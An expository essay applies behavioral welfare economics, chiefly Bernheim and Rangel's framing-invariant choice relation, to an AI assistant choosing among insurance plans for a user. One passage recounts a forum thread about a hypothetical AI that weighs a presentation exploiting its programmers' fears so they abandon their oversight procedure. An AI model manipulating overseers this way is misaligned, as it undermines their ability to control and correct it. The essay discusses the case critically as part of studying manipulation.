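# Framing-invariant choices as what an AI assistant should defer to

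## Why a person's choice can depend on how it is put

People often choose differently between the same options when the description changes. A patient may agree to an operation after hearing how many patients survive it and refuse after hearing how many die, although either number follows from the other. Psychologists call this a framing effect and have collected cases for decades. A framing is any feature of the presentation or setting of a choice that can change what a person picks without changing the options or the information available. Framing effects are a particular problem for economists, who usually judge what is good for a person by what the person chooses. If someone picks differently under two descriptions, this method gives two conflicting judgments.

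Behavioral welfare economics studies this problem. In one of its best-known answers, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose respecting a person's choices where they agree under all framings and, where they conflict, accepting that the choices don't show which option is better. An AI assistant that acts for a person faces a more serious version of the problem because it also writes the descriptions of the options. It could adopt the same rule and defer to its user only on choices that stay the same however it words the question. Whether that would be a good rule depends on how people choose and on what an assistant can find out about a particular person.

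### Choice as evidence of what is good for someone

Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, rather than by asking them. If a shopper could have had an apple or a pear at the same price and took the apple, the economist infers that the apple was better for that shopper. This inference is called revealed preference. It is appealing because the economist can work from behavior that anyone can observe, without an opinion about which fruit is better.

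The inference works only if the shopper's choices are consistent. Suppose the shopper takes the apple when the stall lists apples first, and the pear when it lists pears first. The economist then has to conclude both that the apple is better than the pear and that the pear is better than the apple, and the method gives no way to decide between them.

How serious this problem is depends on why choices deserved attention. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two readings of the standard practice. On the first, a person has objectives, and choices are evidence of them. On the second, "revealed preferred" means only that the person chooses one thing over the other when those are the two options, and choices give proper guidance "because they are choices", whatever may or may not lie behind them. The two readings give the same verdicts as long as a person chooses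 consistently. When two choices conflict, an economist who holds the first reading can suspect that one was a mistake and look for the underlying preference. On the second reading there is no underlying preference to look for, and the conflict is just a fact about what the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel take the second reading, partly because attempts to say what an inconsistent person "really" wants tend to end in controversy.

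AI researchers took the idea of revealed preference from economics, often without much discussion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that researchers who want a machine to learn what people want from their behavior commonly take the economists' theory of rational choice for granted. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats revealed preferences as one possible target for an AI system. It notes in their favor that the system can get the data and that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But it questions whether revealed preferences have any authority over what a machine ought to do, and points out that they give information only about choices people face in real life.

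Still, it can be useful to infer preferences from choices, because many people are poor at saying what they want. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people used either written instructions or their own past choices to convey their attitudes to risk to an AI agent that would then decide for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. But people make each choice under a particular framing, and an agent that learns from their past choices also learns the effects of those framings. A single choice is not enough to determine how much the wording affected it.

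### Six hundred lives

The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. The first group, of 152 students, read that one program would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose to save 200 people for certain and 28 percent chose the gamble.

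A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the programs described by how many people would die. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the certain outcome, and 78 percent chose the gamble.

Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400 out of 600, and the two gambles are also identical. Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment could not catch anyone reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, the fall from 72 to 22 percent in the share choosing the sure option means that at least half of these people would have chosen differently under the other wording. A person who takes x over y under one framing and y over x under another has made a choice reversal.

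Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some neutral point, and the wording can move that point. Readers tend to count up from 600 deaths when the wording is "saved", and down from no deaths when it is "will die". Each further life saved or lost then matters a little less than the one before. If v is the value a person attaches to a gain or loss, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), so saving 200 people for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving all 600. For losses, the same effect makes a certain loss of 400 feel worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so the gamble looks better. The preference can reverse in this way without anyone miscalculating. In the theory, people also distort the probabilities, which adds to the effect here.

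Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students given the imaginary epidemic problem. In their other problems, framing effects persisted when real money was at stake. They also report, from experiments on insurance, that more people accept a sure loss over a larger but uncertain one when the sure loss is called an insurance premium.

How people respond to their own reversals matters at least as much for an assistant. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people with a definite preference are normally unaware that another framing exists or that it would have changed their answer. They would want their preference not to depend on the framing, but are often unsure what to do when they learn that it does. In some of the problems Tversky and Kahneman posed, the advantage of one framing becomes obvious once people see both. In the disease problem,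 however, readers who have seen both versions know they must give up one of the two answers but have no evident reason for choosing which.

### An assistant that can predict the answer

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to pick one of three health insurance plans. The lean plan costs the least each month but leaves the user to pay a large part of any medical bill. The full plan costs the most and pays for nearly everything. The middle plan is between them on both counts. The user would choose the full plan if the description began with the cost of a serious illness, and the lean plan if it began with what each plan costs in a year when nothing goes wrong, even though both descriptions contain the same figures in a different order. However the plans are described, the user never chooses the middle plan when either of the others is available.

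A human broker describes the plans, hears the client's choice and carries it out. The broker's wording affects that choice, but the broker mostly doesn't know how. An assistant with years of the user's messages can predict how this user will react to each opening sentence, and it has to open with something. If it opens with the illness, the user will choose the full plan, and if it opens with the quiet year, the user will choose the lean plan. Telling the assistant to do what the user says doesn't help, because it can obey perfectly in either case. That instruction would only settle the matter if the user already had an answer, and between these two plans the user has none until the assistant has decided how to ask.

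The point came up early in online discussion of "friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably acts in people's interests. In Douglas_Reay's thread *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, an AI named Albert has to report a danger to its programmers. Albert predicts that a neutral slide presentation will lead them to follow their agreed oversight procedure, against its advice. It also predicts that they will set the procedure aside if it shows them a second presentation, built around their private fears and their weak grasp of exponential growth. Most of the participants argue about whether Albert may use the second presentation, but VAuroch argues that even the neutral one is manipulative. VAuroch says that anyone who can reliably predict your reactions "cannot help but manipulate you", because even choosing slides over plain text changes your response in a way the predictor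 knows.

If different wordings would lead a user to different answers, no wording leaves the choice wholly to the user, and an assistant that predicts the user's answers well will know which one its wording favors. Influencing a choice this way isn't necessarily manipulation. A doctor who tells a patient the plain truth about his lungs, knowing that he will stop smoking, has not manipulated him.

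The assistant has two obvious ways out, and both have problems. It could refuse to look at its predictions, much as some participants in the thread wanted Albert to commit never to manipulate its programmers, or not even to simulate how it might. But as another participant pointed out, an AI that wants to learn about its programmers' values has to get a response from them, and in doing so it already acts on some expectation of how they will react. The assistant could instead choose a wording at random. That would remove any suspicion of steering, and it would be fairer than letting an insurer choose the words. But chance would then decide whether the user got the lean plan or the full plan, and it would be odd to describe the result as what the user wanted.

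*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes a similar but broader argument that AI systems, as they become more personal and persistent, unavoidably help form the preferences they are supposed to serve. A later version adds that aiming only to satisfy expressed preferences therefore does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their agreement by shaping what they want. In the insurance case, the shaping need not be sinister or even deliberate, since putting one set of figures first is enough to cause it.

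### Deferring only where the answers agree

If the user would give the same answer under every wording, the assistant's choice of wording can't affect the decision, even if the assistant knows in advance how the user would react to each one. This suggests that the assistant should find out what the user would choose under many framings, and treat only the choices that are the same in all of them as the user's will.

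Probing here means finding out what a person would choose under many framings, either by asking them or by predicting their answers. The assistant would collect framings that leave the plans and the facts about them unchanged, probe the user's choice under each, and compare the results. For the insurance user, it would learn that the middle plan loses to each of the others under every framing, so it could drop that plan on the user's own authority. It would also learn that the choice between the lean plan and the full plan changes with the framing, so it has no such authority to pick between them. A single question would not have revealed this, because the user would have answered it confidently.

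No single paper appears to set out this whole procedure, so the proposal combines parts of published work. The central part is Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, on which one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They had in mind an economist or public planner who observes choices from outside, and their paper does not discuss conversational AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to the test itself in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where they check whether the raters whose judgments train AI systems give the same rating when only the wording of an item changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a related formal rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Under this candidate rule, an AI system may influence a person only if the result is at least as good as the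 system doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold.

Economists have also proposed something similar. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* argues that nudging people toward better choices ignores how much they differ, while leaving them alone does little about their mistakes. It proposes using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people get closer to what they would choose on their most considered judgment, with all the information available at the time. This is more ambitious than the proposal about framings, which doesn't try to improve the user's judgment and only identifies which of their existing reactions stay the same across framings.

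In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI designers should correct for behavioral effects such as framing at all. Doing so seems to presuppose "true" values that the effects obscure, and they wonder whether such values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might throw away valuable information, or give someone cover to remove inconvenient feedback. The first worry has less force against a rule like Bernheim and Rangel's, which assumes no hidden values and only declines to rank options when the choices conflict. The other two fully apply. The user who wanted the full plan after reading about serious illness may have been responding to something important, which is lost if a rule sets the answer aside because another description would have changed it.

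*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that because preferences shift with time and context, an assistant should instead answer to the standards of a good assistant, much as we expect a good broker to do more than record an order. This is a real alternative, but it still leaves the insurance user's assistant with a decision to make. A good broker also has to know when a client's answer is the client's own, and has no obvious way to tell if the client chooses the full plan today but would have chosen the lean plan under another description.

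## The rule that respects only choices on which all framings agree

Bernheim and Rangel turn their rule into a ranking of the options, with a gap wherever the person's choices conflict. They first set out the idea briefly in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007). Its guiding principle is that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. Bernheim and Rangel use mathematics to work out how far this principle, which is easy to follow when a person's choices agree, still applies when they conflict.

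### Situations and choices

A choice situation (X, d) pairs a set of options X with a framing d. X contains what the person can get, as far as they know, and d covers what a planner deciding on their behalf would ignore, such as the order of a list or which box is already ticked. An assistant changes X if it leaves the middle insurance plan off the list, but only d if it gives the same figures for the same plans in another order.

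For each choice situation, C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose. Economists call C the choice correspondence. The set usually contains one option, but it contains several if the person would be happy with any of them. Bernheim and Rangel don't restrict how an analyst determines C. The analyst can watch people choose or draw partly on other evidence, so an assistant could fill in C with predictions, provided they are right.

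The analyst selects a welfare-relevant domain, the choice situations that may serve as evidence of what is better for the person, and may leave some choices out. Deciding what belongs in the domain is hard, but Bernheim and Rangel take it as given in their mathematics and make only two assumptions about it. Assumption 1 is that the domain includes every finite set of options under at least one framing. Assumption 2 is that the person is willing to choose something in every situation in the domain. The choices don't have to be consistent. The framework still applies if someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, or switches from x to y when z is added to the options.

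### Why not look for a hidden utility?

An economist who reads choices as evidence of objectives would suppose that the insurance user has a settled preference between the full plan and the lean plan, and that one of the two descriptions distorts it. But the choices don't show which one. Perhaps the user prefers the full plan, and the description that begins with a quiet year makes illness seem remote. Or perhaps the user prefers the lean plan, and the description that begins with a serious illness is frightening. Both explanations predict the same choices under both descriptions, but they support opposite recommendations.

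Bernheim and Rangel argue that, in general, a utility function representing someone's choices only summarizes those choices, so it can't settle a conflict between them, and "any appearance to the contrary is deceiving". They accept utility functions as a way to describe and predict behavior, but give them no independent role in judging what is good for the person.

This argument shows only that choices can't reveal the hidden preference. Other evidence might. If the user misread the lean plan's deductible, that would be a good reason to distrust their choice of that plan. Bernheim and Rangel accept such evidence as a reason to leave a particular choice out of the domain, but once the domain is fixed, only the remaining choices matter.

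Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, keeps the rule but now bases it on the idea that people are the best judges of their own well-being, provided they understand what their options lead to. He also doubts that people have a true preference to find. In his view, they form an overall judgment only when something calls for one, and the weight they give each consideration depends on what the context brings to mind. On this account, the insurance user weighed illness against monthly cost twice and got different results, without misreporting a preference either time. Bernheim says this picture rings truest to him, but the rule doesn't depend on it. If he is right, though, more data about the user would not reveal a true preference.

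### Three ways of comparing two options

Revealed preference ranks x above y based on a single choice. Bernheim and Rangel replace it with relations defined over every counted situation in which both x and y are available.

- x R′ y holds when the person is never willing to choose y without also being willing to choose x.
- x P′ y holds when x R′ y holds and y R′ x does not. The person is sometimes willing to choose x and not y, and never the other way round.
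- x P* y holds when the person is never willing to choose y.

P* is the strictest of the three relations: x P* y implies x P′ y, which in turn implies x R′ y. When the person always chooses exactly one option, P* and P′ are the same relation.

P′ and P* can differ when the person is sometimes willing to take any of several options. Suppose someone will take only tea when the choice is tea or coffee, only coffee when it is coffee or juice, and only juice when it is juice or tea, but will take any of them when offered all three. Then tea P′ coffee, coffee P′ juice and juice P′ tea, so a planner who uses P′ to mean "better than" would rank the drinks in a circle. None of the three P* rankings holds, because the person will accept any drink when all three are available. Bernheim and Rangel therefore build their account of welfare on P*, which they call the unambiguous choice relation.

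An option x is a welfare optimum in a set if no option y in that set satisfies y P* x. If neither x P* y nor y P* x holds, the welfare ranking of the two options is ambiguous. A single choice of y when x is available, from any set under any framing, is enough to rule out x P* y.

### Three framings and then a fourth

Suppose a second insurance user, less predictable than the first, is comparing the same plans: the full plan A, the lean plan B and the middle plan C. The assistant predicts this user's choices under three framings. Framing 1 begins with the cost of a serious illness, and the user ranks the plans A, B, C. Framing 2 begins with a year in which nothing goes wrong, and the user ranks them B, A, C. Framing 3 is a table that lists the plans from most cover to least, and the user, who tends to favor whatever comes higher up, ranks them A, C, B. Within each framing the user picks the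 highest-ranked plan on offer, and every choice counts.

Three plans make four sets with more than one option, so there are twelve choices to look at.

| Plans on offer | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | B | A |
| A and B | A | B | A |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C |

Plans A and C appear together in two rows of the table, and the user never picks C in either, so A P* C holds. No other ranking holds. A P* B fails because the user picks B under framing 2, and B P* A fails because the user picks A under framings 1 and 3. B P* C fails only because the user picks C over B under framing 3. C P* B fails because the user picks B over C under framings 1 and 2, and C P* A fails because the user picks A over C under all three framings.

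When all three plans are available, C is not a welfare optimum, because A beats it. Nothing beats A or B, so both are optima. As with the first user, the assistant can drop the middle plan but can't choose between the other two. Which plans it can drop depends on which are available. If the insurer withdraws the full plan, only B and C remain, and the user's choices conflict over those two, so the assistant can no longer drop the middle plan.

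Framing 4, added to the first three, is an application form on which the middle plan is already ticked. Under this framing the user ranks the plans C, A, B, and so picks C even when A is available, which means A P* C fails. The other P* rankings had already failed, and further choices can't restore them, since each holds only if a certain kind of choice is never made. No P* ranking is left, so all three plans are optima.

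One tick on a form was enough to remove a ranking from P*. As the analyst adds framings to the domain, P* can lose rankings but never gain them. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the relation is usually coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. The effect would be strong for an assistant, because it can think of many more framings than an economist can observe. If the user had not noticed the tick and believed the form was blank, the assistant might have grounds for leaving out framing 4. Without such grounds, it has to treat a ranking that survived three framings the same as one that never held.

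### Why the ranking has no circles

Gaps in a ranking are a nuisance, but a cycle would make it useless as a guide. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, an assistant could keep replacing the user's plan with one that ranks higher forever. It could also charge a small fee for each replacement, which is why economists call a person with such preferences a money pump.

P* has no cycles. Suppose it had one, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on up to xₙ, and xₙ P* x₁. Take the set of exactly these n options. By Assumption 1, the set counts under at least one framing. By Assumption 2, the person is willing to choose something from it under that framing. But whichever option that is, the option before it in the cycle is also in the set and beats it. By the definition of P*, the person is then unwilling to choose it, which is a contradiction.

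Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 is somewhat stronger. It rules out any circle of R′ and P* links with at least one P* link. Suppose x₁ P* x₂ and every other link is R′. The person won't choose x₂ from the set of all options in the circle, because x₁ is in it. Since x₂ R′ x₃, the person is willing to choose x₃ only if also willing to choose x₂, so x₃ is out. The same step rules out each remaining option in turn, ending with x₁. The person is then unwilling to choose any option, which violates Assumption 2. A planner can therefore use R′ for "no worse than" and P* for "better than" without creating a circle.

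A ranking without cycles always leaves at least one optimum in a finite set, meaning an option that nothing else in the set beats. If we start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it, we never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach an optimum.

The proof used choices from the whole set of n options, and choices between pairs would not have been enough. Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1 shows why. It has no framings, only three options and one person, who picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}. Using only the pairs, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so every option has a better one and there is no optimum. But the person picks a from the full set although c is available, so c P* a fails. That leaves a P* b and b P* c, with a and c unranked, so a is the only optimum in the full set.

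So P*, unlike an ordinary ranking, need not be transitive. Here a P* b and b P* c hold, but a P* c does not, because the person picks c when only a and c are on offer. Bernheim and Rangel don't think this matters much, since a ranking without cycles is enough to identify improvements and optima.

Comparing options two at a time would be the natural way for an assistant to learn what someone prefers, but it is not always safe. Bernheim and Rangel mention that such choices may deserve more trust than others because people may take in the information better when the decision is simple. But they point out that the guarantee against circles is lost when the domain contains only pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs and 1,013 sets of two or more. Nobody would answer a thousand questions about insurance, and although an assistant could predict the answers, it would have little chance to check most of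 its predictions.

### Options that nobody picks

In Example 1, the person always picks c when the options are a and c. Yet a is also a welfare optimum in that set, because the person picks a from {a, b, c}, which prevents c from ranking above it. It may seem strange to treat an option as possibly the best in a set from which the person never picks it.

Bernheim and Rangel defend this with a story about jam, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper can always take nothing, but takes strawberry jam when offered it with any one other flavor. Faced with thirty flavors, the same shopper takes nothing. One could say that taking nothing is best for the shopper when there are thirty flavors, because that is what the shopper does. One could also say that strawberry is best, because the shopper takes it over every alternative when the decision is less overwhelming. Bernheim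 and Rangel think the choices support both judgments, and under P* both options are optima.

In general, x is an optimum in a set if, for each other option y in the set, the person is willing to choose x with y available in some counted situation, which may involve a different set. Strawberry passes this test against each other flavor, and against taking nothing, in the short lists. Raspberry fails if the shopper never takes it when strawberry is available.

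The two verdicts about jam conflict because they come from different sets of options, a list of two flavors and a list of thirty, rather than different framings. They would still conflict if the shop presented both lists in the same way. P* requires agreement across sets as well as across framings. If an assistant sent its user forty insurance plans and the user gave up and kept the old one, then under the rule this would not prove that the old plan was best.

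But calling an option an "optimum" here means only that the person's choices don't rule it out, and a long list of optima may be a sign that they rule out very little. Bernheim and Rangel consider a narrower definition, on which an option is optimal in a set only if the person would pick it from that set under some framing. They reject it because it often doesn't determine whether a change is an improvement. Suppose a user would always pick the best of ten plans but is now on the ninth-best. If the assistant can't get them the best plan, it still needs to know whether the fourth-best would be an improvement. That requires a relation between pairs of options, such as P*.

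### The most it can rank without overruling anyone

If the person picks x from a set in any counted situation, x is an optimum in that set, because y P* x would require the person never to pick x when y is available. Someone who relies on P* therefore cannot conclude that a counted choice was wrong, given the available options. Bernheim and Rangel regard this as a libertarian feature of the rule.

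A rule that never ranked anything would also never overrule a choice, but P* ranks as much as any such rule can. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2 covers every relation Q that never overrules a choice, meaning that whatever the person picks from a set is unbeaten in that set according to Q. They prove that whenever x Q y holds, x P* y holds too, and they call P* the most discerning of these relations.

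To prove this by contradiction, suppose x Q y holds but x P* y does not. Then in some counted situation the person was willing to pick y when x was available. But Q ranks x above y, so y was beaten there. Q has therefore overruled a choice, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

The theorem implies that a fuller ranking must treat some of the user's choices as mistakes. Under the first three framings, the second insurance user picks the full plan over the lean plan twice and the lean plan once. An assistant could go with the majority and rank the full plan higher. It would then have to say that the user's choice of the lean plan under framing 2 was a mistake, and its only evidence would be that the choice was in the minority.

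Horan and Sprumont (2015), in *Welfare criteria from choice*, construct a complete ranking for someone who makes one choice from each set, without framings. The person's pick from the full set ranks first. The analyst then removes it, and the person's pick from the remaining options ranks second, and so on. Horan and Sprumont prove that this is the only way to complete P* that satisfies two conditions: the names of the options make no difference, and if two patterns of choice yield the same ranking, any pattern that mixes them, set by set, yields it too. In Example 1, their method ranks a first, b second and c third, which overrules the person's choice of c when only a and c are available. By Theorem 2, any method that fills a gap in P* will overrule a choice somewhere.

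*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* restates the result as three requirements on any measure of what is better for a person. The measure must not rank options in a circle. If the person never picks y when x is available, it must rank x above y. If the person picks x in a counted situation, it must not rank anything else on offer above x. Bernheim shows that P* is the only relation that meets all three and calls it "the only game in town". The last two requirements are enough to single it out, because the second requires every ranking that P* makes and the third rules out any others.

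The rule depends mainly on the requirement that no counted choice be improvable. Bernheim defends this requirement by arguing that the analyst has already removed every identifiable mistake when deciding which choices count, so anyone who can show that a remaining choice was a mistake should have removed it then. This is a good answer when the evidence is clear, but it is less convincing when an assistant thinks a choice was only probably a mistake, because the framework counts each choice fully or not at all.

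### When each framing has its own ranking

The second insurance user chooses by a fixed ranking under any one framing, but the ranking changes between framings. Theorem 3 covers this case. It assumes that every set of options counts under every framing, and that under each framing d the person picks an option that maximizes a utility function u_d. Then x P* y holds exactly when u_d(x) is greater than u_d(y) for every d.

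To see why, suppose x has the higher utility under every framing. Then the person never picks y when x is available, so x P* y holds. Conversely, suppose x P* y holds and the person is offered only x and y, under each framing in turn. The person never picks y, so x must have the higher utility under every framing.

The person then resembles a committee with one member for each framing, and P* contains the rankings all members agree on. Economists already knew this idea as multi-self Pareto optimality, which treats a person as several selves and looks for changes that make every self better off. Bernheim and Rangel reach the same criterion without supposing that a person actually has several selves. The problem in Example 1 can't arise in this case either, because if every member has a consistent ranking, the rankings they all agree on are transitive, and comparing options in pairs is enough.

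Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to check every framing. Bernheim and Rangel discuss Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's finding that showing people an arbitrary number before they choose can change how much they value something, although their choices remain consistent with one another afterwards. Suppose a person values an amount y of one good and an amount z of another at u(y) + d·v(z), where d depends on the number and lies between 1 and 2. A change that loses 3 units of u and gains 2 units of v is worth 2d − 3, which is −1 when d is 1 and +1 when d is 2, so the person's choices conflict across framings. If the change loses only 1 unit of u, it is worth 2d − 1, which runs from 1 to 3 and is always positive. Because the value of the change is linear in d, checking d = 1 and d = 2 is enough, even if there are infinitely many framings. An assistant that understood how a framing affected its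 user could avoid a lot of probing this way, though few framings are likely to work so simply.

### Comparing only pairs

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a very similar framework. In it, a choice problem *(A, f)* is a set A paired with a frame f, and x ranks above y if the person picks x from the pair {x, y} under every frame. Because choices from larger sets can't remove a ranking, their relation contains every ranking in P* and may contain more.

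The pairwise relation and P* can differ in the jam story. Suppose the shopper would also take strawberry when the only alternative was taking nothing. The pairwise relation then ranks strawberry above nothing, but P* leaves them unranked because the shopper took nothing when there were thirty flavors. Anyone who thinks long lists simply overwhelm people will prefer the pairwise ranking. In Example 1, however, the pairwise relation is cyclic, so it gives no guidance about the full set. The two relations are the same for the second insurance user, as they are whenever the conditions of Theorem 3 hold.

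Salant and Rubinstein avoid circles by restricting the behavior they consider. In their main results, the person chooses by a consistent ranking under each frame, which is enough to make the pairwise relation transitive. They add a second condition: if the person picks x from each of two sets, there must be some frame under which the person picks x from the two sets combined. With this condition, the options the relation leaves unbeaten in a set are exactly the ones the person would pick from it under some frame.

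One of their examples shows how this can fail. Someone ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the highest option in a good mood and the lowest in a bad mood. Every pairwise choice reverses with the mood, so neither relation ranks any option above another. The person chooses y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good mood, but never chooses y from all three. Yet y counts as a welfare optimum among the three. This case resembles the strawberry jam example but is harder to defend, because y is the middling choice in either mood.

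One of Salant and Rubinstein's reservations about inferring well-being from choices can be seen in their model of limited attention. In this model, a person considers only the first few options in some order of prominence and picks the one they like best among them. The frame is how many options the person considers. The pairwise relation and P* then both rank a above b exactly when the person likes a more and also notices it first. Noticing affects the ranking as much as liking does, although only liking reflects what the person wants. If the insurance plan a user would like best is far down the list, it ends up unranked against a worse plan at the top. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) reports that other theorists have reached a similar conclusion, using a model in which an analyst who relies on P* gets an inattentive person's preferences wrong.

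In response to a related complaint about choices from lists, Bernheim says the critics have left out a step. He argues that if there is evidence that people overlook items lower on a list, they misunderstood their options, and the analyst should exclude those choices before applying P*. Bernheim can therefore use evidence about attention to decide which choices to ignore, while Rubinstein and Salant can use the same evidence to infer the person's underlying preferences.

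The two methods can disagree even about a choice that never changes. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options on two occasions, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Both times b comes above a, so b P* a holds. Now suppose that the person has one settled ranking but sometimes reports it wrongly, and that whenever they reverse two options, they also reverse everything between those two in the settled ranking. Only two settled rankings could have produced both reports, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and each puts a above b. If this account of the person's mistakes is correct, the one comparison that stayed the same was wrong both times. We can't tell from the two reports whether it is correct, and Bernheim and Rangel would object that another account could fit them equally well. But the example proves that if people have settled preferences, a choice can stay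 the same across framings and still go against them.

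## What counts as a framing and which choices count

To work out P*, an analyst first has to decide whether a difference between two choice situations lies in the options or only in the framing, and which of a person's choices belong in the welfare-relevant domain. Both decisions are inputs to the mathematics, not results of it. The same behavior can produce a nearly complete ranking or no ranking at all, depending on how the analyst decides.

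### Would it change if someone else chose?

Almost any feature of a choice could go into the description of the options. For example, an analyst could treat the full insurance plan at the top of a list and the same plan at the bottom as two different options. A user who took the plan in one position and refused it in the other would then be consistent, because they never faced the same option twice. But if the analyst did this with every feature, each option would be available in only one situation, and the analyst would learn nothing from choices. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that, for practical reasons, the description of an option has to leave some features out.

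One test of whether a feature belongs to the framing is to imagine that the person hands the choice over to a planner. Suppose the planner must give someone either a red car or a green car. The planner can ask which one that person would choose, because the color means the same thing whoever chooses. Color is therefore a feature of the car. The hour at which the person had to decide, however, describes their act of choosing and changes when the planner chooses instead, so it belongs to the framing. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applies this delegation test to hunger. Being hungry when ordering a meal is part of the framing, but being hungry when eating it is not, since the same person eats the meal whoever orders it.

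An assistant that signs a user up for an insurance plan actually carries out this handover. The deductible is the same whoever signs. The order of the plans on the user's screen and the pre-ticked box are no longer part of the choice once the assistant fills in the form, so they are framings.

The test is most useful for choices over time. Suppose that on Monday a person would order fruit for Thursday's lunch, but on Thursday would order cake. An analyst could make this person consistent by writing the day into the options, so that "cake, chosen by me on Thursday" is a different thing from "cake, chosen by me on Monday". But a planner who orders the lunch can only provide options like "cake, chosen by the planner on Thursday", and the person has never chosen among those. Dropping "by me" and "by the planner" doesn't help, because the planner would then have to order fruit if ordering on Monday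 and cake if ordering on Thursday, as if the planner's timing affected the person's self-control. Bernheim and Rangel note that no existing work on time inconsistency adopts that standard. They treat fruit and cake as the options and the day of choosing as a framing, and accept that the choices conflict.

The delegation test gives worse results when people care about the act of choosing. Bernheim describes someone who can either share a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it. This person always shares it, under every framing, because keeping it would make them feel guilty, but they might be happier if somebody else imposed the selfish division. Offering them a choice between dividing the money and having the selfish division imposed would not reveal this, because choosing the imposition would also make them feel guilty. Bernheim uses the case against economists who hope to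 infer well-being from choices, but it is also a problem for the delegation test. Because the guilt comes from choosing, the test counts it as framing, although it may be what matters most to the person. An assistant that took over the decision would be guided by choices the person made to avoid guilt, even though taking over might remove that guilt.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, count a feature of a choice as a framing only if it doesn't change which option the person prefers, a condition they call frame separability. Someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer has not shown a framing effect, because the season changes which one they prefer. The delegation test gives the same answer, because the weather is the same whoever orders. A form that makes one option tedious to select is a framing, as long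 as the tedium doesn't change which option the person would like to have. But frame separability requires the analyst to know already what a person's preferences depend on, whereas the delegation test only requires knowing what would change if someone else made the choice.

Goldin and Reck also list the presence of an irrelevant extra menu item as a possible framing, while Bernheim and Rangel treat it as a change in the set of options. This disagreement doesn't affect P*, which covers every counted set and every counted framing. P* does depend on whether two things count as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel don't insist on their own test for that. They point out that analysts who use different tests, and so reach different conclusions, can at least see where they disagree.

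### Wordings that add a fact

Bernheim and Rangel define the set of options X as depending on the objective information available to the person. An assistant that adds a relevant fact therefore changes X, so if the person then chooses differently, that does not count as a choice reversal.

Suppose the user was about to take the lean plan when the assistant mentioned that it doesn't cover the user's usual hospital. The user takes the full plan instead. The remark changed the set of options the user was choosing from, even though the plans kept the same names, so the switch doesn't show that the user's choices between these plans are unstable.

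An assistant often adds a fact and changes the framing in the same sentence. It might say, "The lean plan doesn't cover your hospital, so let's start with what a serious illness would cost." If the user then switches to the full plan, the cause could be the fact about the hospital or the decision to start with illness. To separate them, the assistant needs to know what the user would choose under each opening, both with and without the fact. Without the fact, the user takes the full plan when the description opens with illness and the lean plan when it opens with a quiet year. With the fact, the user might take the full plan under both openings, which removes the conflict and ranks the full plan above the lean plan as far as these choices go. Or the user might still take the lean plan when the description opens with a quiet year, in which case the conflict remains among the informed choices.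 An assistant that compared only the old wording with the new one would see the same switch in either case.

So the assistant has to settle the facts first, include all of them in every wording, and vary only the presentation. When it learns a new fact, it has to revisit the framings it has already used, because the earlier answers were to a different problem.

Some wordings are hard to classify as framing or information. "Most customers your age take the middle plan" states a fact about the customers, not the plan, but a user who thinks those customers compared the plans carefully could reasonably learn something from it. A pre-ticked box may carry no information, or the user may read it as a recommendation from someone who knows the plans. Even in the disease problem, a reader who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, was not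 comparing the same programs under both descriptions. Bernheim and Rangel's definitions don't settle such cases, so someone has to judge what a reader would learn from the words.

It is also unclear when information counts as available. If the exclusion of the hospital was on page 30 of a policy document the user had already received, the user arguably had the information all along. In that case the assistant's remark didn't change X, and the user had misunderstood X when choosing the lean plan. If nobody had told the user, the remark did change X. For an economist studying shoppers, the available information is roughly what is on the label. An assistant can look up almost any fact within seconds, so almost every fact is available to a user who thinks to ask. But users can't think to ask about everything, so the assistant ends up deciding which facts every wording should include.

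### Why more situations mean fewer rankings

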